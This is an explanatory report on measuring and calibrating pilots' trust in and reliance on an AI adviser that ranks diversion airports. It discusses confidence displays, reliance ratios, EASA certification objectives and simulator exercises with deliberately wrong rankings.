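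Both too much and too little trust can do harm. Lee and See's examples of too much trust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the overall match between trust and capability, and add further terms for how trust should vary.

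| Term | Meaning | Poor example with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The level of trust matches the system's capability | The captain expects 99% of rankings to be right when 94% are |
| Resolution | Trust changes as much as capability does | Reliability drops from 98% to 60%, but her trust drops only from 95% to 90% |
| Functional specificity | Trust differs between the system's functions | She trusts its crosswind assessment because its fuel figures are always right |
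| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes over time and between situations | She trusts it as usual although the weather reports are now two hours old |

A captain can get the first row exactly right and fail on the others. Suppose one diversion in ten involves a wet runway and a strong crosswind, and the adviser is right in 60% of those and 98% of ordinary diversions. Its overall reliability is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 94%. A captain who expects 94% every time is right on average, but she trusts the adviser slightly too little in the ordinary cases and 34 percentage points too much in the dangerous ones.

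Averaging over pilots can hide errors in the same way. If half expect the adviser to be right every time and the other half expect it to be right 88% of the time, the group's average is also 94%, although no pilot has the right expectation. A manufacturer should therefore compare trust with reliability separately for each pilot and each kind of situation.

### Can experience calibrate trust?

Pilots learn how an autopilot behaves by using it on every flight, but they won't learn the AI adviser's reliability that way because diversions are rare. The 32 pilots in the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues had a median of 2,500 flying hours but only 1.5 diversions. A diversion also gives poor feedback, because a crew that lands safely at the top-ranked airport never finds out whether the second-ranked one would have been better.

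When people have so little experience with a system, a single event can have a large effect on their trust. According to Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect, and any mistake then quickly erodes their trust. They cite a study in which one pilot predicted that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off. Pilots who did so would lose the protection of a system that Hobbs and Li credit with saving 13 pilots' lives.

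Training can teach pilots some of what experience with a system does not. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: what the system does and how well (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). Drawing on research about trust between people, they report that trust based on several of these is more stable than trust based on one. A pilot who knows that the adviser had little training data on wet runways in crosswinds can treat a bad ranking in those conditions as a known weakness, while a pilot who has only seen good rankings may conclude from a bad one that the whole system is useless.

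A course can also shift trust in the wrong direction, and a pilot cannot learn from it how reliable today's ranking is. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people must keep recalibrating their trust as a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. They need information at the moment of the decision to do this.

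### McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether such information helps pilots. Their decision aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. They argued that users who know only a system's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow it.

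Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Both groups had the aid, but one knew only its overall reliability, while the other also saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence in its ability to do its task.

The pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy better. Attitude, behaviour and flight safety all improved in the same experiment, which is unusual and makes it the best evidence for giving pilots a confidence display.

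The result applies only partly to the diversion adviser. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can often feel or see that the aircraft is not recovering, so she has a cue besides the confidence display. A crew flying towards an airport with a closed runway has no such cue until someone tells them. Instructor pilots may also be better than average at using an extra indication, and 28 approaches in one experiment gave them far more practice than an airline pilot gets with diversions.

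The experiment also did not compare the confidence display with having no aid. The earlier icing study by Sarter and Schroeder did make that comparison, and it found that wrong information was particularly harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Displaying confidence might reduce that harm, but a manufacturer would have to include a group without the adviser to find out whether the display eliminates it.

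### When does a confidence figure deserve display?

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that rankings marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. The manufacturer can check this by running the model on cases not used in training, grouping them by displayed confidence, and counting how many rankings in each group were right. The figures below are invented.

| Displayed confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
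|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| 90% | 300 | 246 | 82% |
| 70% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| All cases (average 84%) | 1,000 | 824 | 82% |

Average confidence (84%) is close to overall accuracy (82%), but rankings marked 90% are right only 82% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because with 300 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 86%.

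Splitting that row by operating conditions reveals a worse problem. Suppose 240 of the 300 cases were ordinary and the system ranked 217 of them correctly (90%), while the other 60 combined a wet runway with a crosswind and it ranked only 29 of those correctly (48%). The stated "90%" is then accurate in ordinary conditions but far too high in the conditions where the captain most needs a warning. A manufacturer should check that stated confidence is accurate in each important part of the operational design domain before showing it to anyone.

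Zhang and colleagues note that confidence information has repeatedly improved reliance in earlier experiments, but that well-calibrated scores are often hard to achieve and models can be wrong with high confidence. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless. If 82% of the adviser's rankings were correct and it marked every one 82%, the scores would match its average accuracy but would not help the crew judge whether a particular ranking was correct.

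Calibration is harder to measure for diversions because somebody has to decide which rankings were right, and Zhang and colleagues observe that most diversion decisions have no inherently right or wrong answer. A panel of captains could label the test cases, but where they disagree, "90% confident" has no clear meaning. It may be better to show confidence in something that can be checked, such as whether the aircraft can stop on the available runway. Even then, the figure covers only what is in the data, so the system could show 95% confidence about the stopping distance on a runway that closed an hour ago if the data doesn't include the closure.

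Accurate confidence figures have a drawback too. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for a hidden target in radar-like images, each shown for one second. An aid then reported a target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, or gave no advice. Each figure was accurate because a target was present in exactly that percentage of the trials where the aid gave it.

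With the clearer images, the students reported a target in about 77%, 52% and 34% of those trials, which looks like good calibration. But when the aid was 75% confident and there was no target, they reported one 63% of the time, compared with 36% without advice. Some increase is reasonable, because a doubtful observer should lean towards "yes" when a target is present three times in four. However, leaning this way also makes people worse at catching the aid's confident errors. If those errors could be serious for the diversion adviser, the manufacturer needs to know how often they occur before it decides to display confidence.

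Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although its confidence figures were equally accurate for both groups. With the less clear images and 75% confidence, students who were told the aid was advanced reported a target in about 20 of 24 trials, compared with about 18 for those told it was obsolete. A course that praises the adviser's technology could therefore lead pilots to rely on it more, even though the system hasn't changed.

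For the adviser, the manufacturer could ask whether crews check a ranking more often when its confidence falls from 95% to 50%, and whether crews who see the confidence figure accept more wrong rankings rated at 95% than crews who don't. Displaying the figure is justified if the first answer is yes and the second is no. If both are yes, showing only low-confidence warnings might be safer, since they would give captains a reason to check without a high figure discouraging them from checking other rankings.

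### Questionnaires, agreement and checking

Each common measure captures a different part of the problem.

| Measure | Records | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | What pilots say about the system | What they do under pressure |
| Estimated accuracy | How often pilots expect the advice to be right | Whether they act on that estimate |
| Agreement with advice | How often the final choice matches the advice | Whether the advice caused the choice |
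| Checking behaviour | Which pages pilots open and whom they call | Whether they understand what they find |
| Eye tracking | Where and for how long pilots look | What they conclude from it |
| Reliance ratios | How advice changes right and wrong first choices | Cases in which pilot and system make the same mistake |

Questionnaires are inexpensive, and their scores are somewhat related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in following advice (0.425² ≈ 0.18). The study's task did not involve choosing airports, so the correlation could be higher or lower for pilots, but manufacturers would be unwise to substitute questionnaires for observation.

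General questionnaires about a person's character are weaker still. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%. Anyone using the scale to identify people at risk would have picked the wrong ones. Lee and See suggest this may be because people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust.

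After the simulator session, the manufacturer could ask pilots a more useful question: "Of the next 20 rankings with a wet runway and a crosswind, how many do you expect to be right?" The manufacturer can compare their answers directly with the adviser's test results, which it can't do with a trust score of 5.8 out of 7.

Agreement with an AI adviser is hard to interpret because pilots can agree with a recommendation without relying on it. In Zhang and colleagues' medical scenario, six of the eight pilots with the combined version used the system's recommendation to confirm a plan they had already made, and would probably have chosen the same airport without it. The tool also let pilots edit its criteria. Some changed them until their favourite airport ranked first, then took the ranking as confirmation. In such a case, a high rate of agreement may show only that pilots adjusted the system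 to match their own preferences.

Advice that resembles the user's own habits has the same effect. SESAR's MAHALO project built a machine-learning tool that proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. In simulations with controllers, the researchers varied how closely the proposals matched a controller's own way of solving conflicts and how much of its reasoning the tool displayed. Controllers may accept a familiar solution more readily, but a tool that imitates its user will tend to share the user's mistakes, so high acceptance of familiar advice is not evidence of calibrated trust.

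Records of how pilots check the advice are closer to what the manufacturer needs. They should include radio calls and what pilots say aloud. In the Hanover scenario, some pilots thought of the traffic themselves and others said they would ask air traffic control about it, which a tablet log would not have shown. Eye tracking can show whether a pilot looked at a figure that was on the display all along. Neither kind of record shows that the pilot compared the figure with the ranking, so the tester still has to look at the final choice.

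### Two reliance ratios

Researchers ask people for a first choice, show them the advice, and then ask for a final choice, so that they can separate the effect of the advice from mere agreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, reports that this two-step design has become standard in recent studies.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed for such data. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right choice when their first choice was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a right first choice when the advice was wrong.

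Suppose 200 pilots each plan one diversion with the adviser, again with invented results.

| First choice | Advice | Pilots | Final choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

RAIR = 40 / 50 = 0.80

RSR = 11 / 20 = 0.55

Correct advice fixed four in five wrong first choices, but nearly half of the pilots who had been right gave up their choice when the adviser was wrong. Overall agreement and accuracy hide this and make the adviser look like a clear success. Suppose that the nine pilots who gave up a right choice took the adviser's airport, and that the ten in the last row had first picked the same wrong airport as the adviser. The final choice then matched the advice in 179 of 200 cases (90%). Pilots were right in 171 cases (85.5%), up from 140 (70%) before they saw the advice.

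The adviser alone was right in 170 cases, so the pilots added almost nothing to it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes Schemmer and colleagues' framework as applying only when person and system together do better than either alone, and this group meets that condition by one case. Someone who always knew whether to believe the pilot or the adviser would have been right in 190 cases, but no one could achieve that in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, which is the best decisions possible from the information in the person's judgement and the system's advice.

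Reporting the two ratios separately also shows which one a design change improves. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a study in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. An adviser with the same pattern would score better on average without being any safer when it is wrong.

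The ratios have two weaknesses that matter for certification. Wrong advice is rare, so RSR usually depends on few cases. With 11 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.74. The ratios also leave out the 130 pilots whose first choice matched the advice, whether both were right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the two agree. A safety assessment still has to count the ten pilots in the last row, because they were heading for the wrong airport and the adviser's agreement may have kept them from looking further.

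### What changes when pilots choose first?

Asking for a first choice changes the pilot's task. In service, a captain would see the ranking while still forming a view. In the test, she has to look at the weather, compare airports and commit to one before the ranking appears. This gives her a reason to notice when the ranking conflicts with her choice and the knowledge to judge the conflict, both of which make her more likely to reject wrong advice.

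That is why researchers also use a forced first choice as a remedy for over-reliance. If the manufacturer uses it only in the test, RSR will probably be too high for the adviser as sold. RAIR may be too low, because some pilots will defend an airport once they have named it. The extra step also takes time, so a crew with ten minutes in the test has less time to deal with the advice than a crew with ten minutes in flight.

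The manufacturer can avoid making crews choose twice by comparing two separate groups. One group plans the diversion without the adviser, and the other sees its ranking from the start. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second head for the closed runway, the adviser has raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points. This design needs more crews and does not show which pilots the advice misled, but it keeps the task as it would be in service.

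Alternatively, the airline could make the first choice part of the procedure, which would make the test realistic. Some of the pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed suggested this, and one compared it to a captain who keeps his own preference to himself until the first officer has spoken. The procedure would suit an airport closure with an hour to spare much better than smoke in the cabin.

### ET-02 as a pair of limits

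Read literally, EASA's Objective ET-02 forbids any risk of over-reliance, but no test could show that the risk is zero. Even if 60 crews each rejected a wrong ranking, the true rate of acceptance could still be almost 5%. An error is also not always a sign of over-reliance, because some crews would pick a bad airport without AI support, as one of eight pilots did in Zhang and colleagues' study.

A manufacturer could also easily comply with the ban by making the adviser's advice so tentative that crews ignore it. Crews would then lose the benefit of its correct advice on diversions. ET-02 becomes testable if over-reliance is defined as accepting more wrong advice than a stated limit, and if each such limit is paired with one for under-reliance. The limits below are illustrative and use Lee and See's terms.

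| Design question | Limit on over-reliance | Limit on under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Does reliance match the adviser's reliability? | At least 85% of right first choices survive wrong advice | Right advice corrects at least 70% of wrong first choices |
| Is the crew better off with the adviser? | Crews commit to an unusable airport no more often than crews without it | Crews choose a clearly best airport at least as often, and no later |
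| Does reliance change with displayed confidence? | Crews check outside sources in at least 90% of cases at 50% confidence | At 95% confidence, crews take no more than two minutes longer than crews without the adviser |
| Does reliance differ between functions? | After a wrong crosswind assessment, at least 90% of crews check the crosswind in the next exercise | At least 80% still use the fuel figures, which were right |
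| Does reliance follow changes over time? | When weather reports become too old, at least 95% of crews stop using the ranking | When fresh reports arrive, at least 80% use it again |

The group of 200 pilots would pass the under-reliance limit in the first row, scoring 0.80 against a limit of 0.70, but would fail the over-reliance limit, scoring 0.55 against 0.85. The manufacturer must not average the two scores, because the design would then have passed a single limit of 70%, since 51 of the 70 pilots who disagreed with the adviser (73%) ended up right.

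The limit on over-reliance is stricter in this row because accepting an unusable airport is usually worse than passing up a slightly better one. If an adviser mainly serves time-critical emergencies, the manufacturer might reasonably tighten the other limit, since rejecting good advice wastes minutes the crew don't have.

These questions complement the earlier exercise of ten diversions, which tests whether crews check less over time. That exercise could detect growing over-reliance, but a crew that spent twenty minutes checking everything and never used the ranking would get a perfect score.

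Under-reliance and over-reliance may also need different remedies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that supporting explanations, shown only when a person's trust in the advice is low, reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much. An AI adviser could hardly measure a captain's trust during an emergency. But a manufacturer whose tests showed under-reliance could add explanations to the rankings that crews most often reject, then check that crews did not start accepting more wrong rankings.

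### Is trust the wrong target?

None of the limits in the table concerns trust as an attitude, so a manufacturer may not need to measure it. A captain's choice of airport can put an aircraft on a closed runway, whatever her opinion of the adviser. Attitudes can also improve without changing behaviour much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. The review also found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, so two manufacturers could both report it and mean different things.

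This argument seems right for acceptance criteria. An authority should not base its approval of an adviser on a well-calibrated trust score from pilots, or let a good score offset their failure to reject wrong rankings.

Trust is still worth measuring because tests show reliance only in the situations they include. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance particularly when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation is unanticipated. Manufacturers are most likely to leave such situations out of their test scenarios. If crews reject every wrong ranking in the simulator but say afterwards that they expect the adviser to be right in any weather, they may still accept a wrong ranking in an unfamiliar situation.

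Attitude also helps explain why a crew relied on the advice. Two crews may both accept the closed runway, one because they are sure of the adviser and the other because they doubt it but have no time to open the notices. Their reliance is identical, but the first crew needs better information about the adviser's limits, and the second needs the runway status beside the ranking.

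## Does practising with AI errors in a simulator work?

In laboratory experiments, people who have seen an automated aid fail check it more carefully afterwards, mainly for the kind of failure they have seen. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether practising with such failures helps airline pilots catch wrong AI advice.

An airline might want pilots to learn from practice that the diversion adviser can be wrong, how to recognise certain kinds of wrong ranking, or how to recover after accepting one by finding another airport while they still have the fuel to reach it. A short briefing can teach them that the adviser can be wrong. Simulator time is better used for recognition and recovery, and most of the experiments concern recognition.

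### Students who met failures in training

Several of the main experiments come from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had side tasks to keep them busy.

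The group's first experiment on training, published in 2008, had 24 participants. Everyone was warned that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. At the end the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the participants who followed it tended to be those who had been checking least. The researchers concluded that experiencing failures in training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it. With so few participants, they could make only a very rough estimate of how many fewer people would follow wrong advice after such training.

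Also in 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested practice with a different kind of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Half of their 24 engineering students practised with an aid that did not respond to two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that worked perfectly. Both groups had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

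When the aid first stayed silent about a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with silent failures. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Practice with silent failures had taught students to doubt the alarm but not the diagnosis. The earlier experiment showed the reverse, since practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, according to Bahner and colleagues.

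When the aid stayed silent a second time, 22% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had been trained. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had from the training. The main benefit of an exercise may be that people first experience a failure where it can do no harm.

Another research group found a similar pattern after a longer gap. They trained 45 people on a simulated process for three and a half hours and tested them a week later. People who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow its wrong diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults.

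For the diversion adviser, this suggests that a captain who has practised with closed runways may learn to read the notices but still miss worsening weather that the adviser fails to flag. A syllabus that covers only wrong rankings would probably do little to help captains catch omitted warnings.

### How long does one failure help?

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar aid in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The students had first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, and all received one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

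| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference in the totals is statistically significant in the test that Reichenbach and colleagues used (p < 0.03), but it is based on only 11 errors. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p value just under 0.05.

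The benefit may not last long. Almost all of the difference in the table comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one student. These numbers are too small to establish that the effect fades, and the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect overall. But even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, and an airline would want the effect to last for months.

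Other results are more encouraging. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the data needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, without taking significantly longer. Their trust dropped sharply after the failure and recovered only slowly while the aid was correct. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that failures affect users more strongly than good experiences do.

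More checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary data. The other five had opened it all, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or nothing of it. The remaining student apparently saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A captain could likewise open the runway notices out of habit, look at the closure and still divert to the closed runway.

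The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is more pessimistic than these experiments seem to support. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because training can reduce an error without preventing it. A fall in the error rate from 20% to 5% would be a large improvement for most purposes, but a manufacturer could not claim that trained crews always catch wrong advice.

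### Would the effect carry over to pilots?

The participants in the Berlin experiments whose backgrounds are known were engineering students, and they worked alone on a task they had learned a day or two before. Airline pilots have years of practice and work in pairs, so they might do better. But they also have long experience of automation working well, and a few minutes of simulated failures may do little to offset that.

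For the results to apply to the diversion adviser, several conditions would have to hold:

- The pilots can find data that contradict the wrong ranking, as the students always could.
- They still check after a gap of months, although the experiments tested people within hours or after a week.
- One or two failures are enough to change the habits of people who rarely divert. The students used their aid every few minutes.
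- Pilots treat the adviser in flight as they treated it in the simulator, where they expected trouble.

A controller's work with a sequencing tool meets some of these conditions better. The controller uses the tool constantly, monitors traffic at the same time, and may see it fail fairly soon after the exercise. Testing the training on controllers first would make sense, although a good result would not show that it works for pilots.

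Researchers disagree about how far laboratory findings on automation apply to experts. According to one well-known model, the more a system automates, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Some recent studies of experts in realistic simulators did not find that pattern, but other researchers reply that there are too few such studies to reject the model. The findings from the training experiments have been tested even less with experts in realistic simulators.

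The evidence on AI advice is also thin. In a diagnostic task on wound care, 210 people received recommendations, some of them wrong, from an AI-enabled system. People with certified wound-care training agreed with the wrong recommendations less often. Their training covered wounds rather than AI errors, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so people who chose it may have been more careful anyway. The result still suggests that knowledge of the job helps people judge advice, which also matters for how pilots keep their planning skills.

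### Rehearsed events and real surprises

Pilots already practise emergencies regularly, but research on that practice gives reason for caution. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three events that their regular training is required to cover. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came as they usually do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly.

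The likely explanation is that pilots had practised responding to problems but not recognising them. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure does not need to work out what is wrong. An exercise in which the instructor announces that the adviser is about to make a mistake would have the same flaw, and it would matter more there because recognising that the ranking is wrong is most of the crew's task.

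*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman et al., 2018) compared pilots who practised in varied, unpredictable scenarios with pilots who practised in a more predictable way. The pilots with varied practice did better in a surprise test afterwards. Their task was to control a damaged or malfunctioning aircraft, not to judge advice, but this evidence from pilots still supports varying the adviser's errors instead of repeating one memorable example.

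Crews who arrive for a session on the adviser will look for a wrong ranking, even if the instructor varies the exercise and hides the error well. Airlines can surprise crews more by putting a wrong ranking into a session about something else, such as a hydraulic fault, without warning them.

### An exercise for the diversion adviser

The manufacturer should supply the errors because it knows the most about the adviser's weaknesses. It can take them from test cases the model got wrong and from conditions outside the operational design domain. An instructor who invents errors may choose ones the adviser would never make, such as recommending an airport on the wrong continent, and crews could spot these without checking anything.

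A simulator can produce the error by running the real model on inputs known to mislead it, or by displaying a ranking written in advance. With the real model, crews see the same reasons and confidence they would see in flight. A scripted ranking is easier to control, but somebody has to write its reasons too. If these sound vaguer than the model's usual reasons, crews may learn to recognise scripted rankings.

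One version of the exercise could give each crew eight short diversions, with about ten minutes for each. The instructor starts each one at the moment of decision, so the crew do not spend an hour flying to it. Three rankings are wrong, four are right, and one is right but looks odd. These are five possible cases:

| Case | What the crew see | What they could use to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Known model weakness | An airport with a wet runway and a strong crosswind comes first | A chart of crosswind limits for wet runways |
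| Missing fact | The top airport's fire service goes off duty before the aircraft arrives | The notices in the briefing package |
| ODD exit with a warning | The adviser flags a three-hour-old weather report | The warning, then a new report |
| ODD exit without a warning | A newly resurfaced runway looks normal in the ranking | A radio report of poor braking, after the crew have entered the route |
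| Odd but correct | The nearest airport comes fourth | The weather page, which shows thunderstorms there |

The first case trains recognition only if the cockpit has such a chart. Otherwise, crews should use the case to practise keeping enough fuel for a second airport.

The odd but correct ranking stops crews from learning to assume that anything surprising is wrong. The order of the cases and the cues in them should also vary between crews. One crew might learn of the fire service's hours from the notices, another from a controller, and another only by asking the airport. If every crew finds the answer on the same page, they may learn to open that page instead of looking for an independent source.

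The crew practise recovery when the radio report of poor braking arrives, because they have already accepted the airport and must now change the plan, recalculate the fuel and tell air traffic control. The Berlin experiments offer little guidance on recovery. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the program as soon as the student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, so they measured only recognition. In the exercise, the instructor should let some wrong choices continue until the crew notice or can no longer reach another suitable airport.

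Before the debriefing, the instructor can ask the crew the same questions that Reichenbach and colleagues asked their students: what did the adviser recommend, which data did you look at, and what did the data show? Comparing the answers with a recording helps separate three problems. If the crew never opened the notices, they need a habit or a procedure for checking them. If they opened the notices but cannot say what was in them, they may have to read the important line aloud. If they saw the closure and accepted the airport anyway, the instructor should ask why, because they may have assumed the adviser had better information.

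The retest should come months later and use an error the crew haven't seen. For example, the adviser might still be using the planned landing weight after a late change to the load. The airline should compare these crews with others who had a lecture of the same length, because otherwise it can't tell whether the exercise or the extra attention made the difference. If 60% of crews rejected the unseen error after the lecture and 85% did after the exercise, a trial would need about 50 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a small airline could hardly run it alone.

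The trial would give the manufacturer three testable questions:

1. Do crews who have practised reject an unseen wrong ranking more often than crews who have had a lecture?
2. Do they accept correct rankings as often as before?
3. When they find out late that a ranking was wrong, do they choose another airport before they run out of alternatives?

### How the exercise could backfire

The most obvious risk is that pilots come to distrust the adviser too much, because an exercise has to show far more errors than they will see in service. Three wrong rankings in eight is an error rate of nearly 40%. If the adviser ranked an unusable airport first in one real diversion in 1,000, a crew would need about 700 diversions for an even chance of seeing one such ranking. A presentation published by the National Academies uses a failure rate of 0.1% to make the similar point that such failures occur but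 the typical user never meets one.

The experiments do not show how serious this risk is. Reichenbach and colleagues measured how often students accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not how often they rejected a correct one. Students who checked more without taking longer probably did not become indiscriminately suspicious.

The instructor can reduce the risk by telling crews the estimated real error rate and explaining why the exercise uses a higher one, then asking them afterwards how many of the next 1,000 real rankings they expect to be wrong. A captain who answers 300 now expects too many errors, even if she caught every one in the exercise.

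Crews may also learn the simulator's pattern. If every session contains one wrong ranking, a crew who find it can relax for the rest of the day. If wrong rankings always come with a hydraulic fault, crews may check carefully during faults and not otherwise. Pilots talk to one another, so a scenario can become widely known within weeks. Some sessions should contain no wrong ranking, and the airline needs enough scenarios to replace those that have become familiar.

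Model updates can also make this training misleading. The adviser's model is frozen in service, but the manufacturer can release a new version. Suppose version 2 handles wet runways in a crosswind correctly but is worse at estimating the effect of ice. Crews who trained with version 1's errors would distrust the adviser where it is now reliable and trust it where it has become weaker. An airline might have both versions in its fleet during the changeover.

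The manufacturer can run every training example through each new version before release. It should withdraw examples that the new model gets right, or keep them as examples of correct rankings, and look for new errors to add. It would also need to tell airlines which exercises belong to which version. Of everything the training teaches, the habit of comparing the ranking with a source that doesn't use the adviser's data will probably stay useful longest.

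### Keeping the skill of planning without the adviser

Crews who use the adviser for years may become worse at planning a diversion themselves. The best-known evidence on how well airline pilots keep their skills in automated cockpits is about flying, not planning diversions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They were still fairly good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised.

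The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Many struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, work out the next navigation step, or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better.

Building a shortlist of airports is much closer to these thinking tasks than to handling the controls. A crew could therefore fly well but have lost much of their ability to plan a diversion. However, the experiment compared pilots at only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly the skill declines. Diversions are also rare, and some pilots may never have been very good at planning them.

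To test for lost skills under EASA's Objective ET-08, the manufacturer needs to test pilots before they start using the adviser and again, without it, two years later. Both times, an assessor would record whether crews found every suitable airport, calculated the fuel correctly and finished in time. A comparison group without the adviser is useful here too, because pilots may do worse in the second test for unrelated reasons. If planning declines only among crews who use the adviser, the airline should add practice without it or change how crews use it in normal flight.

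Practising without the adviser does not replace practising with wrong advice. In another process-control experiment, researchers let people get used to a reliable aid, then either removed it or made it give a wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than removing the aid did. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students had spent a whole session learning to find faults by hand, but 74% still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis instead of finding the right one themselves.

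Crews in recurrent training could therefore alternate between planning a diversion by hand at one simulator visit and using the adviser at the next, without knowing whether its ranking is right. No published evidence shows what interval would be short enough. An airline could start with its existing training cycle and shorten the interval if crews do clearly worse at the second visit.

### What the new simulator rules permit

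In July 2026, EASA announced new European rules for flight simulators. According to EASA's press text, published by the Italian aviation site md80.it, Regulation (EU) 2026/781 establishes the framework, and the certification specification CS-FSTD Issue 1 supports it. FSTD stands for flight simulation training device, which can be anything from a fairly simple cockpit trainer to a full simulator with motion.

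The old system sorted devices into fixed types and levels. Under the new one, each device has a capability signature, which lists its features and how faithfully it reproduces each. An optional method called "task-to-tool" lets training organisations and airlines choose a device for a particular training objective. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* adds that the rules cover touchscreen cockpits and extended reality, which includes virtual-reality headsets.

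This flexibility could suit the adviser's exercise. Comparing airports does not require a moving cockpit, so a crew might do the eight short diversions on a simpler device with the adviser's display, the notices and a working radio. The airline could save the full simulator for the unannounced wrong ranking, where smoke or a hydraulic fault adds workload. The airline would still have to check that what crews learn on the simpler device carries over.

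EASA's announcement does not mention AI advisers or how faithfully a device must reproduce their errors. A simulator could therefore have an excellent signature for its visual system, motion and controls even if its AI adviser were a mock-up that always ranked the airports correctly. Crews could learn from it which buttons to press, but not what a wrong ranking looks like.

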